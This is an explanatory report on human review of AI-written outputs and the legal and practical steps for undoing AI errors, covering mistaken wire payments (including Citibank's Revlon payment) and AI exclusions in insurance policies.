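Review times are easier to interpret. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word letter takes two minutes to read. Someone who approves 60 such letters in an hour has half the time needed to read them and none to open the claim files. The insurer can do a similar calculation before it looks at any log. If reading and checking take three minutes a letter, 1,000 letters a day need 50 hours of work. Four reviewers on eight-hour shifts have only 32 hours, so they cannot be checking everything they approve.

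The time between a draft's arrival and its approval can be a misleading measure of how carefully it was reviewed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Yet the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because drafts sat longer in the queue. An institution should record how long the draft was open on the reviewer's screen.

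Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the AI's code had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Most warning signs have an innocent explanation like this.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject or correct far fewer drafts than contain errors | The drafting system has improved since the last measurement |
| Approvals take less time than reading the draft | The reviewer read it earlier or in another program |
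| Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have become more skilled |
| Complex drafts take no longer than simple ones | The difficult part of each draft comes from an approved template |
| Reviewers rarely open the source records | The review screen already displays them |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for the two review-time patterns in the middle of the table. Its remedies include rotating reviewers between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A seeded-error test can distinguish skilled reviewers from inattentive ones when the logs don't show the difference. Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the institution would slow the system, pause less important work or add reviewers.

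### Whether human review mainly shifts the blame

Some critics think that requiring human review protects institutions more than the people their decisions affect. Green (2021) made an early version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for such oversight. Green found that most research suggested people could not reliably perform the oversight these policies required.

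Green argues that such policies are therefore worse than useless, because they create a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to junior staff, who take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. A police officer in California who signs an AI-assisted report vouches for its facts, even if the department allowed only ten minutes to check an hour of footage. Michigan later reversed many of its unemployment fraud findings, even in cases where an investigator had been involved.

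Review works when reviewers have the time, information and power to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system, their training should include cases where it was wrong, and overruling it must not harm their careers. An insurer that ranks reviewers by letters approved per hour fails the last condition, even if its written policy protects reviewers who overrule the system.

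Studies of medical records provide some evidence that reviewers catch errors. *For the record*, a review of research, reports that editing by clinicians reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. This single case is weak evidence that expertise helps reviewers catch errors.

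Many of the systems Green discusses predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and nobody can look up the answer when making the decision. A reviewer can, however, compare a payout with a policy, or a quotation with the judgment cited. Green's criticism is therefore strongest for forecasts and for judgements where the reviewer sees little beyond the system's recommendation, and weaker for factual errors in text that the reviewer has the records and time to check.

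Green proposes conditions on using algorithms, not leaving the decisions to them. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval for its case. Seeded-error tests could supply the evidence about oversight, but they could not settle whether the agency should use the system.

A test also affects who deserves the blame. If it shows that reviewers miss 40 percent of errors at 60 letters an hour, and managers keep the same quota, the managers have chosen to release those errors. The result could later be damaging evidence against the institution, which gives some managers a reason not to test. But an institution that never tests has little evidence that its reviewers did more than sign their names.

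## Undoing an output that has already taken effect

An insurer whose reviewers miss 2 percent of errors will still send about two incorrect letters a week, so it needs a plan for correcting them. How much it can undo depends on the kind of output and on what the recipient has done since receiving it.

### The first steps

Suppose a manager at the property company learns at nine in the morning that the assistant has been telling tenants that no late fee applies this month. The fee is $50, and 300 tenants have received the message. The company should take four steps, in this order:

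1. **Stop further releases.** Someone blocks messages about late fees in the release service. Editing the assistant's instructions is not enough. The block should extend to anything that acts on the assistant's output, such as software that updates the rent ledger.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The company saves the prompt, the exact output, the model version and settings, the records the assistant looked up, and the approval log. An engineer who rewrites the prompt or restarts the session first may erase the explanation. Asking the model again is no substitute, because it may answer differently.
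3. **Find everyone who received it.** The tenant who complained is probably not the only one, so the company searches the release log for every message with the same error.
4. **Correct it before they act.** The correction quotes the wrong statement, gives the right one and asks whether the tenant has already done anything because of the message. A named person approves it.

The company can write to the tenants before it knows why the assistant made the mistake. Finding the cause may take days, and tenants can spend the rent money in the meantime.

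One person should direct the whole correction. BankersOnline's *Phil & Kathy's Inc. v. Safra National Bank of New York* describes how Harris Trust, a bank, tried two separate ways of fixing a faulty $1.5 million wire. Both succeeded, so the beneficiary received $3 million. The customer sued the bank that had accepted the amended order, and lost. An AI agent told to "fix the payment" could easily cause the same duplication if an employee were also fixing it.

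### How delay can amount to approval

An institution that learns of an unauthorised promise and says nothing may be treated as having ratified it, which makes the promise binding on the institution. Silence counts because the other side reasonably expects an objection. Without this rule, an institution could wait to see how a deal turned out before deciding whether to keep it.

For example, a company's AI purchasing agent orders 500 chairs when the company needed 50. The purchasing manager reads the confirmation on Monday but does not contact the supplier until the chairs arrive three weeks later. By then the supplier has bought materials and turned away other work. A court could easily find that the company had accepted the order, especially if staff had started using the chairs.

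A few days of honest investigation should not have this effect, provided the institution says it is investigating. A short message on Monday would be enough: "Our system placed this order in error. Please don't start work while we look into it." The company should avoid taking any benefit from the deal and should pause the automatic invoices and thank-you emails that might confirm it.

Objecting promptly only prevents ratification. If the purchasing agent had apparent authority to order chairs, the contract already binds the company, which can get out only if the supplier agrees or the law of mistake allows it.

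### Withdrawing an offer or a promise

An institution can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, unless it is bound to keep the offer open. The withdrawal normally has to reach the other side to take effect, so a phone call is better than a letter. BMW Toronto's salesperson was right to phone. Acting quickly helps less when the customer also uses an AI agent, because the agent may accept within seconds.

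Once a customer has accepted a mistaken offer, the institution can ask them to cancel the contract in exchange for compensation. A hotel whose chatbot confirmed a room at a tenth of the normal price might offer a discount on a later stay. Many customers would agree, which would end the contract without any argument over whether they should have noticed the mistake.

Whether a promise without a contract is binding depends on whether someone relied on it. A tenant who reads the correction before doing anything has lost nothing by believing the assistant, and the company can normally charge the fee if the rent is late. A tenant who has already spent the rent money on a car repair, expecting no fee, has a good case for not paying the fee. The company can often restore its usual terms for the future by giving reasonable notice, so it might waive the fee until the 15th and apply it after that.

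### Amending a filing or an internal record

A company corrects a quarterly report by filing a public amendment, and its chief executive and chief financial officer have to sign new certifications. The original stays on the public record, and investors who bought shares between the two filings may still have a claim.

Correcting promptly can reduce the penalty. In a 2001 statement known as the Seaboard report, the SEC said it would give credit to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them, repaired the damage and cooperated. It did not commit to a fixed reduction, so a company cannot calculate in advance how much a prompt correction will lower its penalty.

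Rule 11, which governs papers in US federal civil cases, gives lawyers a more definite incentive to correct errors early. A party who wants the court to punish an improper filing must first serve a sanctions motion on the other side, then wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the party cannot file the motion. This protection does not apply when the judge raises the possibility of sanctions. Even then, an early admission helps, because defending the errors, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did, can look like bad faith.

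Internal records need a different kind of correction because people may have worked from them. A drug manufacturer that finds a wrong step in an AI-written procedure has to identify every batch made with it, hold those still in the warehouse and consider recalling the rest. It should also keep the faulty version, marked as replaced, because overwriting it would destroy the evidence of which batches were affected and could look like concealment.

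### Withdrawing an official notice

An agency's power to withdraw a notice depends on the statute. The tax office could usually cancel the café owner's $600 penalty and refund any money it had collected. But a cancellation letter to her does not stop a debt collector who already has the original notice, so the office should first contact whoever is enforcing the penalty. It also has to correct the copies it has sent to other agencies.

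Some effects remain after the agency withdraws the notice. A court can release someone whom the police detained because of a false report, and the state may pay compensation, but the person has already spent days in a cell. An evicted tenant may find that someone else has rented the home. An agency can pay missed benefits later, but the claimant may already have gone without medicine or borrowed at high interest. Michigan was still refunding money two years after it stopped issuing automatic fraud findings.

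For these outputs, a delay before enforcement is more useful than any later remedy. If an agency waits for the appeal period to end before it stops someone's benefits, the recipient has time to point out an error while the agency can still undo it by withdrawing the notice.

### Cancelling or recovering a payment

#### Cancelling the order

Section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers the cancellation of wires and other commercial payment orders. As published in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), it lets a sender cancel if the message reaches the bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. If the two have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must also be verified under that procedure, unless the bank agrees to cancel anyway. A company that revokes its AI agent's credentials after an error should therefore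 make sure that an employee still has working ones, because otherwise nobody may be able to cancel in time.

After acceptance, the sender needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation without it. Each bank that has passed the payment on must also cancel its own order to the next one. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, cancellation is possible only if the original order was unauthorised or the sender made one of three mistakes:

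- the order duplicated an earlier one
- the recipient was not entitled to any payment from the sender
- the amount was more than the recipient was entitled to.

The company's AI agent paid Harlow Supplies $9,600 for a $4,800 bill, which fits the last description. But many mistakes by AI agents fit none of them. If the agent orders the wrong machine and pays the correct price for it, the seller is entitled to the money. The company's dispute is then with the seller over the purchase, and section 4A-211 does not help.

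If the bank agrees to try to cancel an order it has already accepted, the sender must normally cover the bank's losses and expenses, including lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails.

#### Errors that the bank should have caught

Section 4A-205 can shift the loss to the bank only if the bank and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The official comment, printed in South Carolina's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), gives the example of a customer who means to send $1,000 and orders $1,000,000. Without such a procedure, the customer must pay the bank and try to recover the money from the recipient.

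The comment suggests that, to catch each kind of error, the bank could require special verification for an unfamiliar account number, a different code for large amounts, or a unique number on every order to expose duplicates. The customer has to prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have detected the error if it had done the same. If the customer proves both, it owes nothing on a duplicate or a payment to the wrong recipient, and on an overpayment it owes only what it meant to pay.

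The difference in wording between the two sections matters for AI agents. Section 4A-211 compares the payment with what the recipient was entitled to, which an invoice can show. Under the New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* (2014), section 4A-205 compares it with the amount "intended by the sender". The owner of the small company intended to pay Harlow what the company owed, but the company's agent chose $9,600 and sent exactly that, so the bank could argue that the order contained no error. The owner's instruction is better evidence of what the company intended, but a company could avoid the argument by agreeing with its bank that the limits in a recorded instruction define the intended amount.

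A customer entitled to this protection must also check its bank notifications with ordinary care and report the error within a reasonable time, at most 90 days. If the customer reports late, it owes the bank any loss the delay caused, up to the amount of the order. A company that lets an AI agent reconcile its accounts as well as pay its bills could miss the deadline, because the agent may repeat its original misreading.

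#### Asking the recipient for the money

When cancellation fails, the sender can usually claim restitution from the recipient. In *In re Citibank*, Judge Park (2022) describes the return of mistaken payments as the normal legal rule and common sense. One exception protects recipients who have changed their position because of the payment, if repaying it would be unjust. Another, called discharge for value, protects creditors who were owed the money they received.

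Harlow would normally have to return the extra $4,800. It might be able to keep the money if the company also owed it $4,800 on another overdue bill and Harlow had no reason to suspect a mistake. Restitution is of little use if the sender cannot find the recipient or the money is gone, as with the tokens the Lobstar Wilde agent gave away.

### Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

Citibank tested the discharge-for-value exception after a payment mistake on 11 August 2020. It meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but also sent them about $894 million in principal, using ordinary loan software with no AI. *In re Citibank* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022) describes the mistake in detail.

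Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank's job was to pass Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 a few lenders were exchanging their share for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as a full repayment and direct the principal to an internal "wash account", so that only the interest would leave the bank.

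By default, Flexcube wired out every payment that staff entered. To keep the principal in the bank, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled Front, Fund and Principal. Citibank's manual explained this, but the contractor who entered the transaction filled in only the Principal field.

#### Three approvals of the same mistake

Citibank required three people to approve the transaction. The contractor entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three wrongly believed that the Principal field was enough.

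Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not state the amount. The second contractor expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. That calculation fails when the reviewers share a false belief. Hiding each approval from the next person would not have helped Citibank, because each reviewer would have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. The bank needed a check that did not depend on anyone's understanding of Flexcube. Revlon had sent only enough money for the interest, so a rule comparing the outgoing payment with the incoming one would have exposed a gap of $894 million.

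#### The recall

The second contractor found the discrepancy at about nine the next morning. Staff first suspected a software fault and asked technical support to investigate. Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 that afternoon and sent further versions over the following days.

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent and Citibank had just repaid them in full for a loan that was trading at 20 to 30 percent of its face value.

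#### Two rulings

Citibank began suing within a week, and the district court froze the money. After a trial in December 2020, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders in February 2021. They had received exactly what Revlon owed them, had not caused the mistake, and, in Furman's view, had no notice of it. Those facts met the requirements for discharge for value under *Banque Worms*, a 1991 New York decision.

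Furman later refused to keep the money frozen during the appeal. Citibank had warned that it might struggle to recover the money even if it won, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*.

The appeal court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022 for two reasons. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders, unlike the one in *Banque Worms*, were not yet entitled to the principal. They also had enough warning signs that they should have made enquiries. Revlon had to give notice before repaying early, and nobody had received any. The company seemed unable to afford a repayment, and Citibank's statements that day mentioned only interest. An employee of one manager, Allstate, had asked a colleague, "Could this be a mistake?", but none of the ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon.

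The lenders had nothing to gain by asking, since an honest answer would only have cost them the money. The court therefore considered what a prudent person would have done if failing to ask could have caused them a loss. On that test, it decided that the lenders should have asked and would then have discovered the mistake.

Citibank reached agreement with all ten in December 2022, 28 months after the payment. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the bank had by then recovered about three-quarters of the mistaken payments, so more than half of the disputed $500 million had probably come back.

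It was not unique. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. A brief in the appeal argued that banks could not eliminate such errors as long as automated systems needed some human involvement. Replacing the staff with AI agents would remove that involvement but not the risk, particularly if several agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

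### Whether to honour a mistaken statement or contest it

With $500 million at stake, Citibank had good reason to go to court. Most mistaken statements involve far less, and honouring them is often cheaper. If *H* is the cost of honouring the statement, *p* the chance of losing in court and *L* the cost of the case, contesting makes financial sense only if

*L* < (1 − *p*) × *H*.

This assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. For a $4,000 promise and an even chance of losing, the limit is $2,000, or less than seven hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. For Citibank, even a 10 percent chance of recovering $500 million would have justified spending up to $50 million.

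The formula leaves out publicity and staff time. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt only about C$800, but lawyers around the world now cite the case against companies with chatbots. BMW Toronto honoured the figure its chatbot had given after a broadcaster asked questions.

Honouring a statement can be expensive if many people received it. Waiving the late fee for all 300 tenants could cost the property company $15,000. If the company corrects the message the same day and only 40 tenants have already relied on it, it can waive the fee for those 40 at a cost of $2,000 and charge the others as usual. This is usually the best policy for a widespread error, so an institution should ask recipients in the correction what they have already done.

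A public body has less choice. It normally cannot honour a promise it had no statutory power to make, but it may be able to pay compensation.

An institution with insurance should also speak to its insurer before it offers anyone money. Liability policies commonly exclude payments that the policyholder makes voluntarily without the insurer's consent, so an institution that offers a generous settlement on the first day could have to pay all of it itself.

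### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the early years of hacking claims, when insurers found that they were paying for losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies. Lyons expects insurers to do the same with AI, but faster. Insurers particularly fear that one faulty system could cause thousands of identical claims at once.

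In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from a commercial general liability policy.
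- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy part for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve these forms. These requests do not show how many policies already contain the forms. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services.

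The professional liability exclusions matter more for most of the errors described here. General liability insurance mainly pays for injury and damage, so it would not usually have covered a claim by a customer who lost money because a chatbot misdescribed a fare. Evictions are an important exception, because the standard form's definition of "personal and advertising injury" includes wrongful eviction by a landlord, as well as false arrest. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove cover for a landlord whose AI assistant contributes to a wrongful eviction.

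| Loss | Insurance that might cover it | Effect of an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Customer loses money by relying on a wrong answer | Professional liability | Removes the cover if the exclusion is in that policy |
| Landlord wrongfully evicts a tenant | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 removes the cover |
| Wrong safety instructions injure someone | General liability or products cover | CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 removes the cover |
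| Company has to keep a price its chatbot agreed | Usually none, because insurers seldom cover a bad bargain | Little |
| Company's own AI agent overpays a supplier | Often none, because crime insurance is mainly for theft and fraud | Little |

The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and American courts often read that phrase broadly in insurance policies. Suppose an employee writes a letter containing a wrong safety instruction and uses a language model only to correct the grammar. The insurer could argue that the letter was an AI output, and the company could answer that the model had nothing to do with the error. A log that preserves the employee's draft would help settle the dispute.

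The definition of generative AI is also wide, covering trained systems that can create "content or responses". Insurers and customers could disagree over whether a camera system that only marks products as "pass" or "fail" creates a response. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

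Companies also cannot safely rely on a policy that does not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that such policies could lead to disputed claims. According to Erin Kenneally in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, companies can buy AI-specific policies but most have not, and insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, but the new ISO forms support her view.

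A company should check each insurance policy at renewal for an AI exclusion and ask the insurer in writing how it would treat the company's most likely errors. It should also note how quickly it must report a possible claim, and add the insurer to the list of people to call the day it discovers a mistake.
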